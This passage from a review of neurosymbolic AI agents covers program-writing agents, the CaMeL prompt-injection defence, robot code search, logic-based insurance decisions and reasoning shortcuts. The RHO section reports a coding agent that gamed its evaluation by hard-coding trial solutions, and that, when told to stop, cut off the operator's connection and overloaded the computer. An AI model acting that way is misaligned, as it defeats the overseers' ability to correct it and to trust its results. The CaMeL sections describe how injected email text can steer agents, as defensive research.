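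A program can declare parameters but never use them. To catch this, the designer also writes and solves variants of the task, and the executor runs the program on each. A program that returned 20% regardless of the whale's length would fail this variant test, and ABCAgent would reject it. However, the same model writes the program and the expected answers, so a misunderstanding that affects both could go unnoticed.

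For a new task from the family, ABCAgent first tries to fill in the stored program's parameters, using one short model call to find the values and another to verify the result. If that fails, the designer revises the program, which must still solve the earlier tasks.

### Gains and losses

Qi and colleagues compared ABCAgent with agents in which the model chooses every step. Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column gives ABCAgent's model costs as a percentage of the other agent's:

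| Benchmark | Model in charge | ABCAgent | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom (customer service) | 47.4% | 71.9% | 8% |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 58.0% | 60.0% | 18% |
| GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic in words) | 97.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| WorkArena-CF (office web tasks with loops and branches) | 58.3% | 64.3% | 98% |
| GAIA (questions that require tools) | 76.4% | 72.7% | 111% |
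| Augmented GAIA (variants of those questions) | 59.5% | 57.1% | 81% |
| WorkArena L1 (single office web tasks) | 84.9% | 62.4% | 244% |

The two τ²-bench scores count a task only if the agent solved it in all four trials. The τ²-bench costs exclude the one-time cost of writing the program, which ABCAgent recovers after about 1.4 passes through the telecom tasks and 2.4 through the airline tasks.

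Only the telecom and GSM-Symbolic differences meet Qi and colleagues' significance threshold (p < 0.01). They describe the two agents as statistically indistinguishable on WorkArena L1, where ABCAgent's loss has p = 0.041. That description is generous to ABCAgent, which trails by 22 points, because a test with 31 tasks can easily miss a real difference.

The telecom gain is large, but ABCAgent wrote its telecom program from transcripts of earlier tasks, and the other agent didn't have those transcripts. In a separate run, giving them to the other agent raised its success rate on a single trial from 60.3% to 67.1%, while ABCAgent reached 78.9%. The transcripts therefore explain about a third of the gap. The telecom program also has no parameters to fill in or vary, so neither ABCAgent's system for reusing programs across a family nor the variant tests contributed to the gain.

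Little of it comes from neural functions in these results either. None of the stored GSM-Symbolic programs call a model, and only 7.1% of the GAIA programs do. For these two benchmarks, the neural model contributes mostly by writing the code beforehand.

### What reuse and variant tests contribute

On GSM-Symbolic, reuse mainly saves money. Qi and colleagues added ABCAgent's components one at a time on 1,000 of the problems:

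| Configuration | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model in charge | 99.7% | $0.136 |
| New program for every problem | 99.8% | $0.141 |
| Designer also receives the family's old program | 100.0% | $0.214 |
| Variant tests added | 99.7% | $0.216 |
| Parameters filled in without the designer | 99.1% | $0.011 |

Keeping old programs made the system more expensive until it could run them without the designer. It then solved 96% of these problems without writing or revising a program. On augmented GAIA, it solved only 20% of questions this way, because a small change to a question often requires different logic.

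Reuse also helps a program keep working on earlier tasks. On augmented GAIA, reused programs solved 46.9% of earlier questions in their family, compared with 30.5% for programs written without reuse. On unseen questions, the figures were 33.2% and 30.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. On GSM-Symbolic, where the problems are more alike, reuse raised success on unseen problems from 84.2% to 95.8%.

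The variant tests mattered most when a program ran a long loop by itself. On WorkArena-CF tasks with 30 records each, programs accepted without variant tests wrote no records correctly. One of them ignored its input and submitted the same values 30 times. With the tests, ABCAgent wrote 63.9% of the records correctly, compared with 53.3% for the model in charge.

Each WorkArena L1 task is a one-off with no loop, so ABCAgent does all the work of writing a program and then hardly uses it. All these results come from one model and one agent framework, and Qi and colleagues limit their efficiency claims to recurring tasks.

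### CaMeL

The same split can protect an agent from the text it reads. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions that someone else has put in an email or web page, a problem known as prompt injection. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that limits what such text can do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. One model receives only this request and writes a program like this:

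```
email = get_last_email()
address = extract("Bob's email address", email, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow")
```

`extract` is a neural function. It calls a separate model that reads the email but has no tools, so it can only return a value.

An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record for each value. In *SPA* (2026), the record gives the value's origin and who may receive it. `email` is untrusted because it comes from outside, and `address` is untrusted because it derives from `email`. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the rule for sending messages. The message goes out if the address is on the user's trusted list; otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

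The email can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads it. It can still affect the address, and the type `EmailAddress` doesn't guarantee that the address is Bob's. The interpreter uses its records to deal with this.

A value that depends on several others carries all of their restrictions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Anything derived from both may go only to B and C, the readers allowed to see both documents.

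Someone has to write and maintain these rules. Willison also worries that people who get too many approval requests will start to approve everything.

### What the protection costs

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, which simulates tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind reduce the share of tasks solved by up to 30%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's rules halved its score on the banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all 97 ordinary tasks. That version solved 29, while SecureClaw, which lets the model choose each step, solved 59. In 629 tests with hostile text, the adapted CaMeL blocked every attack and SecureClaw missed four.

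Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons leave out a benefit of reliable rules, which is that the agent can ask for approval less often. An unprotected agent should ask a person before every action with serious consequences, while an agent with reliable rules has to ask only when an action might break one. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans, so if a harmless email contains ten tasks, it can ask the user to approve the email once instead of approving each action. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than the system it builds on.

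Garby and colleagues worked on the guarantee itself. They observed that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies between values, and wrote a new interpreter with computer-checked proofs that it tracks values correctly. Their agent scored about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules turned off. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, inherits the limitation of CaMeL's original interpreter.

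*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an agent's program before it runs. The agent writes the program in Scala, and confidential data arrives in a wrapper. The program can process the data inside the wrapper, but the compiler rejects any code there that could write to a file or use the network. The paper reports no significant loss in task performance.

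Computer use is harder for CaMeL because the program has to anticipate every screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that didn't run. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved while watching the screen, the system solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts at each task. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which of the five attempts worked.

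### RHO

Robot programs have grown since *Code as Policies*. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, treat a whole repository of Python files as the robot's policy, meaning the rule that determines its actions. The files call neural models to find objects and choose grasps, and ordinary code handles the rest. A coding agent develops the repository in a simulator before the robot uses it:

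1. The system picks a repository from its collection, and the coding agent edits it. The agent can change several files, run the code in the simulator and read the errors.
2. The system runs the old and new versions on the same small batch of tasks. It normally accepts the new version only if its total score is higher.
3. An accepted version runs on a larger set of validation tasks. The system keeps versions that do best on at least one task, unless other versions cover all the tasks on which they lead.
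4. After many rounds, the version with the best average becomes the policy.

Keeping specialists lets the search follow more than one line of development. A repository that is good only at passing objects between two arms may have a low average score, but later versions can build on it.

On Robosuite, a set of seven simulated tasks, RHO succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials. The previous best system, CaP-Agent0, reached 68.3%, but it revises its code during each trial and can make up to 66 model calls. When CaP-Agent0 had to write its code in one go, it scored 24%. RHO makes all its revisions in advance, in a search that cost $2,821 in model fees.

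| Task (100 trials each) | RHO | CaP-Agent0 with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restack cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Fit a nut | 1 | 0 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Pass an object between arms | 86 | 20 |

RHO's small lead comes entirely from the task of passing objects between arms. Across the other six tasks, RHO succeeded in 67% of trials and CaP-Agent0 in 76%. The result is better evidence that a robot can succeed without revisions during a trial than that RHO's programs are more capable.

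LIBERO-PRO moves objects or changes the wording of tasks from an earlier benchmark. RHO practised only on the original tasks and succeeded in 45.0% of LIBERO-PRO trials, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0 and 12.8% for π0.5, an end-to-end model.

Both the search and the coding agent matter. One editing session with GPT-5.5 and no limit on steps produced a repository that scored 30% on Robosuite. The best repository from the full search includes many checks on its neural functions. It tries a second detector when the first gives a low score, rejects objects of implausible size, and looks again after acting to see whether the action worked.

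The coding agent also needs containment. In early runs it cheated by hard-coding solutions to particular trials. In one case, after being told to stop, it cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer. Elmaaroufi and colleagues now keep the scoring code where the agent can't reach it. They tested RHO only in simulation and expect a real robot to need new perception settings and constants.

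*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) leaves more to the model while the robot is working. A programming agent writes and tests a set of tools, then freezes them, and a second agent chooses which tool to call next. The second agent can respond to events that the programming agent didn't foresee, but this means a neural model again determines the control flow.

### How these programs fail

A program handles only the cases that its author wrote a branch for. If the apple is in a bowl on the counter but the ten-line program checks only the cupboard, drawer and fridge, it returns "no apple found". Foerster and colleagues saw the same problem with weaker planning models, which left out branches for unexpected screens. A final branch can hand the task to a model or a person, but the program first has to detect that something is wrong. None of ABCAgent's 35 failures on WorkArena L1 was an execution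 error.

A neural function can also return a wrong value of the right type. If `find_apple` returns the position of a tomato, the program will chill the tomato. One ABCAgent program for a word game had a parameter that specified which word to find by length, with 1 meaning the longest. The question asked for the second longest, but the parameter was set to 1, a valid number that gave the wrong word. In a loop, one such mistake can spoil every record. On WorkArena-CF, at least 87.5% of ABCAgent's wrong entries were in fields that it got wrong in most records.

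Empty values need similar care. In ABCAgent, a failed model call returns an empty result. This happened 2,231 times on GAIA, and more than half of these failures were timeouts. If `find_apple` returned `None` for both an empty drawer and a lost connection, the robot would move on from a drawer it had never checked. Returning separate values for "no apple" and "no answer" lets the program retry when the call fails.

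Programs for websites also depend on the pages staying the same. If a shop adds a confirmation page, an old program may stop one page early and report that it has placed the order. Similar mistakes can happen even when the site hasn't changed. On WorkArena L1, the browser ended on the wrong page in 22 of ABCAgent's 35 failures. If those runs had succeeded, ABCAgent would have scored 86%, about the same as with the model in charge.

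Fourteen of the 22 were orders that never reached the page with the request number. That number appeared in all 13 of ABCAgent's successful orders, so a program that checked for it before finishing would have caught all 14 failures. Foerster and colleagues had their programs check the screen before each action. Together with other guidance on using a computer, this raised the number of tasks solved within three attempts from 11 to 35 of 60. The kitchen program could take another photograph after `put_on` and return "done" only if the photograph shows the apple on the table.

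## What can be inspected, replaced and proved

If the kitchen robot serves a chilled tomato, a developer can find `inside(apple, drawer)` in the symbolic state, compare it with the photograph and see that perception failed. Supporters of the split expect that people can read the state and the rules, replace one part without retraining the rest, and prove properties of the executor. A system may have only some of these benefits. *STRIPS-WM*, for example, gives a planner exact rules, but its predicates are numbered bits that nobody can interpret.

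### An insurance agent with readable rules

*ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) describes an agent that decides whether an insurance policy covers a claim. Before any claims arrive, Gemini 2.5 Pro translates the policy into first-order logic, and a person can check and correct the result. When a customer's letter arrives, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts facts from it, such as `is_sister(ALICE, BOB)`. It handles one predicate at a time, so changing one definition doesn't affect how it extracts the others. The Z3 solver then decides the claim.

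Z3 combines the rules and facts with the statement that the policy does not cover Alice. If these contradict each other, the claim succeeds, and Z3 returns a small set of rules and facts that prove it. Otherwise the claim fails, and Z3 returns a counterexample, a situation that fits all the rules and facts but leaves Alice without cover. If the letter says that Alice's brother fell ill and the model misses this, the counterexample can include a healthy brother, and a clerk who has read the letter can spot the mistake.

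Peer and Stabinger used private data from three kinds of insurance, with policies of 20 to 50 pages. These are the shares of correct decisions before anyone corrected the rules:

| Method | Travel (130 claims) | Electronics (240 claims) | Dental (230 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, no reasoning | 51.0% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with reasoning | 65.9% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
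| ATA | 72.9% | 74.0% | 88.6% |

ATA did better than the reasoning model on travel claims and worse on dental claims. Its lead on electronics amounts to about two claims.

The stronger evidence for inspection comes from people editing the rules. Peer and Stabinger compared each travel rule with the policy text, without using any of the test claims. Adding missing clauses raised accuracy by 4.7 points, adding missing predicates by 4.8, and clarifying ambiguous definitions by 4.7, bringing it to 87.2%. The best model working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 76.5%. However, the system's designers made the corrections themselves, and for only one policy. A newer model would probably leave fewer errors to correct.

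Readable states also help researchers trace failures. Albinhassan and colleagues could check the state their household agent passed to the planning phase, so they could attribute most of its failures to exploration.

### Replacing the model

Peer and Stabinger also changed the model that reads the claims. These are the results on travel claims:

| Model | ATA, original rules | ATA, corrected rules | Model alone |
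|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.9% | 87.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% | 80.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

Every replacement worked without retraining, and the corrected rules stayed useful with each model. But accuracy with those rules varied by seven points and fell to 76.2% with the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so developers still have to test the whole system after replacing a part. A stronger model doesn't necessarily help. The cheapest of the four models in the table gave the best results, perhaps because Peer and Stabinger had developed the system with it.

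Replacing a part can also repair a known fault, as Yi and colleagues did with their shape recognizer.

### What a proof covers

When ATA approves a claim, the solver Z3 has proved that cover follows from the rules and facts. Z3 is also certain to finish, which isn't guaranteed for first-order logic in general. ATA's rules refer only to the people and objects that the model finds in the letter, so Z3 has a finite number of cases to consider.

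The proof doesn't show that the facts are true. Peer and Stabinger call ATA immune to prompt injection because a customer's letter can't add a rule or dictate the verdict. They accept that an attacker could still alter the facts, and one false fact can be enough to change the verdict. If a letter causes the model to record `is_sick(BOB)` falsely, Z3 can produce a valid proof that the company must pay. CaMeL's guarantee has a similar gap, since an attacker's email can still supply the wrong address.

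Missing facts cause the opposite mistake. ATA treats a claim it can't prove as one the policy doesn't cover, so a customer can lose a valid claim because the model overlooked a sentence. ATA allows for human review, so a company could send every rejection to a clerk.

### Whether people find the errors

Readable rules are useful for checking only if readers notice when the rules are wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods. Each person read rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid and had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win. The rules were short (17 to 49 symbols) and written in signal temporal logic, which states what must be true during given periods of time.

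Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve what they saw, and they were usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, which are the kind of error a safety reviewer most needs to catch. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident.

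In the capture-the-flag study, rewriting the symbols in English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. The readable summaries of access rules that Vatsa and colleagues tested helped far more, perhaps because they showed which requests the rules would allow, while the English version in the capture-the-flag study only restated the formula. Reviewers may need to see the consequences of the rules as well as the rules themselves.

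Familiar names can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues cite experiments in which trained computer scientists reasoned less strictly when formulas referred to real things, because they relied on what they already knew about them. A reader who sees `chilled(apple)` may likewise think about cold apples and forget to check which rule makes the predicate true. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), based on several years of user studies, warns that a tool will apply a misunderstood formula just as it would a correct one.

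There is little evidence on whether symbolic traces help people find errors faster. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) comes closer to measuring error-finding. Its tool divides a model's written reasoning into steps, draws links from premises to conclusions and marks suspected errors in red. Sixteen participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how long people took, so it can't show that the tool saved time. In a separate test, the tool caught 80% of the errors, but 69% of its warnings were false alarms.

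Programs can also check a formal trace. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates a model's explanation of code into a formal version, then tests it with verification tools. The tools confirmed the reasoning in 13 of 20 questions about uninitialized variables and caught 6 of 8 wrong judgments about whether two programs were equivalent.

### Too much to read

A rule set can be open to everyone and still be too long to check. An and colleagues got 1,467 rules from one document. At half a minute per rule, a reviewer would need about 12 hours to read them, without checking how they interact. Diagrams can also be too tangled to check. Participants in the *When the Chain Breaks* study couldn't tell which steps were connected when many links crossed.

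An approved claim is easier to inspect when a clerk can read just the few rules that Z3 used. But the clerk can't tell from those rules whether the policy's formal version is missing one that should have applied. Someone still has to compare the whole rule set with the original text, as Peer and Stabinger did.

### Goal graphs

*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) proposes a smaller structure, the goal graph, for people and models to read. Each point is a goal, and arrows show which goals must come first. For the apple errand, "chilled apple on the table" depends on "apple chilled", which depends on "apple in the fridge". The agent retrieves the part of the graph that concerns its current task.

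The graph can constrain the agent loosely or strictly. In the loosest setup, a program adds the retrieved goals to the prompt as advice, which the model may ignore. In the strictest, the program rejects any action whose prerequisites the agent hasn't met. For example, if the model tries to put a warm apple on the table, the program blocks the action until "apple chilled" is marked as done.

The only experimental results are from Minecraft. A language model built a goal graph with 703 goals and 1,653 links from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. GraphRAG, which stores facts about individual things, produced 12,388 nodes from the same material. On the hardest tasks, crafting diamond items, Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded 66.1% of the time with the goal graph and never with any of the alternatives. Gemma 3 succeeded 31.7% of the time with the goal graph and at most 11.5% with the alternatives.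 Models that can already work out long sequences of steps would probably gain less from the graph.

The language model that extracts the graph can get the order of steps wrong, so Leung and colleagues advise treating the graph as a hypothesis to verify. They consider it more dangerous for the model to decide wrongly, while the agent is running, that a goal has been met. For example, it may mark "apple chilled" as done after only two minutes. The gate then opens, and a person reading the record still sees every step in the right order. They recommend requiring evidence from the environment, such as a thermometer reading in the kitchen, for important goals.

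### Right answers from wrong symbols

The gate failed because "apple chilled" didn't mean that the apple was cold. A symbol can be easy to read and still not mean what its name suggests, which is the main objection to the claimed benefits of separating perception from execution. The problem is clearest when a system learns its symbols only from whether the final answer is right.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a logic language that can train a neural network this way. In one example, the network classifies two handwritten digits, and a logical rule adds the results. The training data give only the correct sum. The logic program calculates how changing each of the network's probabilities would affect the chance of getting that sum, and training adjusts the network to make it more likely. The network learns to read digits without labels for individual digits.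 Developers can then use it with rules for adding longer numbers, without more training.

Now replace addition with exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. A network looks at a photograph of each switch and gives the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that they are up. The probability that the lamp is on is then:

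P(on) = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

The training data say only whether the lamp was on. Suppose the network learns to call every raised switch "down" and every lowered switch "up". Its probabilities become 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, and the formula becomes (1 − p₁)p₂ + p₁(1 − p₂), which has the same value. The network gets every switch wrong and every answer right:

| Real switches | Network's symbols | Predicted lamp | Real lamp |
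|---|---|---|---|
| Down, down | Up, up | Off | Off |
| Down, up | Up, down | On | On |
| Up, down | Down, up | On | On |
| Up, up | Down, down | Off | Off |

More photographs won't help, because the training data already cover all four cases. Using the same network for both switches won't help either. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that ordinary training can't escape such a solution, because the network already has the best possible score.

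Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a network misidentifies concepts but still reaches the right decisions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Its network can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop correctly. If developers reuse that network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

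All three benefits of the split are at risk when the network labels pedestrians as red lights. The car's explanation shows "red light" when the car stopped for a pedestrian. The network fails when someone replaces the rules. A proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true does not cover the mislabelled pedestrians.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network that never classifies the fridge as open will never break the rule "when the fridge is open, close it".

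### How common shortcuts are

The number of possible shortcuts depends on the rule and on how the network receives its input. If one network reads both switches together, it can report each of the four combinations as either of the two that give the same lamp state. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 ways to get every answer right, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network reads each switch separately, the only shortcut left is to report both switches reversed. With three inputs read together, XOR allows 4⁸ − 1 = 65,535 shortcuts.

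In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three-input XOR with DeepProbLog and two other methods. For each method they kept 30 runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and all of these runs had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of runs had learned one, depending on the method.

The share fell to zero on both tasks when the network had to process each input separately. If the same network reads all three XOR inputs, it can only reverse all or none, and reversing all three changes the answer. Addition is also safer than two-input XOR. Two copies of the digit *d* add to 2*d*, so the sum reveals the digit, while two identical inputs to XOR always give 0. The digit reader in the original DeepProbLog example had this protection.

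Separate processing wasn't enough for the networks to learn the right symbols when the training data were incomplete. In one test, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 85 to 99 out of 100 for the sums but were all below 1 for the digits. On real driving images, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the car's actions and 39.4 for the 21 symbols behind them.

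Checking the rules before training can reveal the risk of reasoning shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules excludes all shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large rule set.

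### Remedies

Several remedies add information that the final answers don't contain. Their effect on the two switches shows why some work better than others:

| Remedy | Effect on the reversed switches | Result in the 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Label some symbols | A few labelled switches expose the reversal | Driving symbols rose from 39.4 to 60.5; actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2 |
| Train on a second task | Asking "Are both switches up?" exposes it | Learning sums and products together raised digit scores from 0 for sums alone to at least 98 |
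| Rebuild the image from the symbols | None, because reversed symbols carry the same information | Digit scores stayed near 0 on the incomplete data |
| Encourage equal use of every symbol | None, because the reversed network can use both equally | Digit scores stayed near 0 for two methods and reached 54 for the third |

Developers can reduce the labelling work by anchoring each symbol to a few labelled examples, as *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes. In theory, anchoring can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of the same thing form clear groups, but neither anchoring nor full labelling removed every shortcut in the driving task. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead adds general knowledge about the symbols to the training objective.

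When no remedy is practical, a system can at least warn its users. One method trains 5 to 10 networks and pushes them toward different solutions. If half of them reverse the switches, their average probability for "up" is 50%, so the user knows not to trust that symbol.

The problem gets harder when a system also learns its rules, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong symbol and still produce the right answer. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) found that even combinations of remedies often failed to recover both the right symbols and the right rules.

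### Whether pretrained models avoid the problem

Most of the household agents described earlier use a vision-language model that was never trained through the executor. The model learned words like "up" and "down" partly from captions that people wrote, so a consistent reversal like the one in the hallway seems unlikely. In their 2025 survey, Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to help for this reason.

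The models can still get individual facts wrong. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) notes that vision-language models often invent facts, particularly about images unlike those they trained on. In an experiment in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), Qwen3-VL proposed a complicated rule for a set of images and missed a simple one about roundness. The survey also describes "symbol hallucinations", in which a model writes both the symbols and a program that uses them, and gets good results even though the symbols don't match the input.

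Shortcuts can also return when developers fine-tune a pretrained model using only the executor's final answers, because the model again gets no direct correction for a wrong symbol. Choosing between prompts by counting completed tasks carries a milder form of this risk. Developers can guard against both by checking a sample of the symbols against labelled images, as well as checking the answers.

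Other mismatches come from the designer and can arise without any model training. An insurance policy may define "relative" to exclude cousins, so ATA stores a written definition with each predicate. In the kitchen, `chilled(apple)` becomes true when the robot completes the `chill` action. If the fridge is unplugged, the apple stays warm, but the state still lists it as chilled.

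## When the split beats an end-to-end model

A team that builds the split has to choose predicates, check translations and keep the rules up to date, none of which an end-to-end model needs. Whether this extra work is worthwhile depends on the task. The split has had its best results with robots that follow strict rules over many steps. The strongest evidence against it is that some recent language models plan about as well as dedicated planners.

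### A contest on Towers of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on a simulated robot arm. The robot had to move a stack of blocks from the left platform to the right, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. With n blocks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks need 7 and four need 15.

The neurosymbolic system learned its PDDL rules and motor skills from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a full game of Towers of Hanoi. A planner chose the moves, a detector located the blocks in two camera images, and small neural networks carried out each move. Duggan and colleagues compared this system with π0, a vision-language-action model that turns images and an instruction into arm movements. They fine-tuned π0 on 300 episodes, half of them full three-block games, and gave it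 one command, "Play Towers of Hanoi". They also trained a guided version of π0, which received the correct next step from an optimal plan.

| | Planner with learned skills | End-to-end π0 | π0 told each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves completed | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three-block games completed | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block games completed | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
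| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

If π0 completes each move 87% of the time and its errors are independent, it should finish the seven-move game with three blocks 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of the time, close to the 34% it achieved. Errors in movement can therefore explain most of its failures with three blocks. Duggan and colleagues found that it mostly missed grasps and positions and seldom made moves in the wrong order. With four blocks, the game takes 15 moves, and at the same rate π0 would have finished about 12% of games, or six in 50, if it had chosen the right moves. It finished none, and seemed to repeat the moves it had learned for three blocks.

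The guided version had a perfect plan and still didn't finish a single game, so better motor skills account for much of the neurosymbolic system's lead. The planning was also fairly easy to replace, since GPT-5, now well out of date, wrote an optimal plan from pictures of the start and the goal 84% of the time.

The neurosymbolic system needed fewer demonstrations but got more human help. A person labelled the transitions between states, and the data recorded which transitions were feasible. That record probably conveyed the rule about block sizes, which π0 had to learn from the demonstrated games. The user also gave the planner its start and goal, so the test left out turning images into a correct symbolic state, the step that caused *ViPlan*'s grounding agent so much trouble in the simulated house.

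Training took 34 minutes for the neurosymbolic system and more than 40 hours for π0. It also used about 19 kilowatt-hours less energy, but that much electricity costs only a few dollars, so the time saved probably matters more to a single team. In use, the neurosymbolic system ran without a graphics processor and needed about a tenth as much energy as π0 per three-block game, a saving that adds up across games and robots.

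All of this evidence comes from one puzzle, one family of vision-language-action models and one simulator. Towers of Hanoi suits a planner unusually well because the rules fit in a sentence, every block is visible, and household knowledge doesn't help. Duggan and colleagues suggest similar systems for industrial assembly, which shares some of these features, but the result is weak evidence for how well the split would work for tidying a living room.

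### Keeping the plan without the planner

*NS-VLA*, the robot-control paper that contrasted the two formulas earlier, offers a middle course. A fixed grammar splits an instruction into steps, so "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes "pick up the bowl", "place it in the drawer" and "close the drawer". A pointer marks the current step. It advances only when a small neural classifier predicts that the step is complete and a rule about the gripper is satisfied, so a "pick" step can't end unless the gripper is holding something.

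The system uses no search and no full symbolic state. The neural policy still receives the camera images and the whole instruction along with the current step, so the system tolerates errors better than a strict split. In one test, a reworded instruction ended with a request to make sure the drawer was closed, but the grammar produced only the pick and place steps. The robot completed the whole task anyway, probably because the policy could still read the full instruction. A planner given only those two steps would have left the drawer open.

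With five demonstrations per task, the system solved 76.5% of a set of simulated tasks, while the same neural policy without the steps solved 71.2%. On versions with altered lighting, wording or camera angles, the system scored 51.8% and the policy alone scored 45.4%. On a real arm, with 100 trials each, the system scored 60% and the policy alone scored 40%.

The largest simulated gain, on tasks with several steps, is less certain. The system solved 42.0% and the plain policy averaged 29.3%, but the plain policy varied so much between training runs that the standard error of its average was 14.7 points, larger than the gap between them. Removing the step plan and its pointer at run time also lowered the success rate by only 2.6 points in the paper's test. Most of the benefit seems to come from training, where the policy can practise "pick up the bowl" on every task that includes it. A team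 that prefers an end-to-end model might get much of this benefit by dividing its demonstrations into steps, which *NS-VLA* does automatically by detecting when the gripper opens and closes.

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version with a graph of steps and a memory of what has happened. Its 75 trials so far test only a visual cue that shows the robot where to look, so it isn't known whether the graph helps.

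### Language models as planners

The best evidence against a separate planner comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp. They generated 360 new planning problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of objects. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or a search program of its own. VAL, the plan checker described earlier, then rejected every invalid plan.

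Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234 with half an hour for each. In a second test, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner but deprives a language model of clues:

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
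|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The models have improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Memory of well-known puzzles can't explain all of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized scrambled versions of four domains, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone. But it never recognized the other four, and scrambling them lowered its score there by only seven problems.

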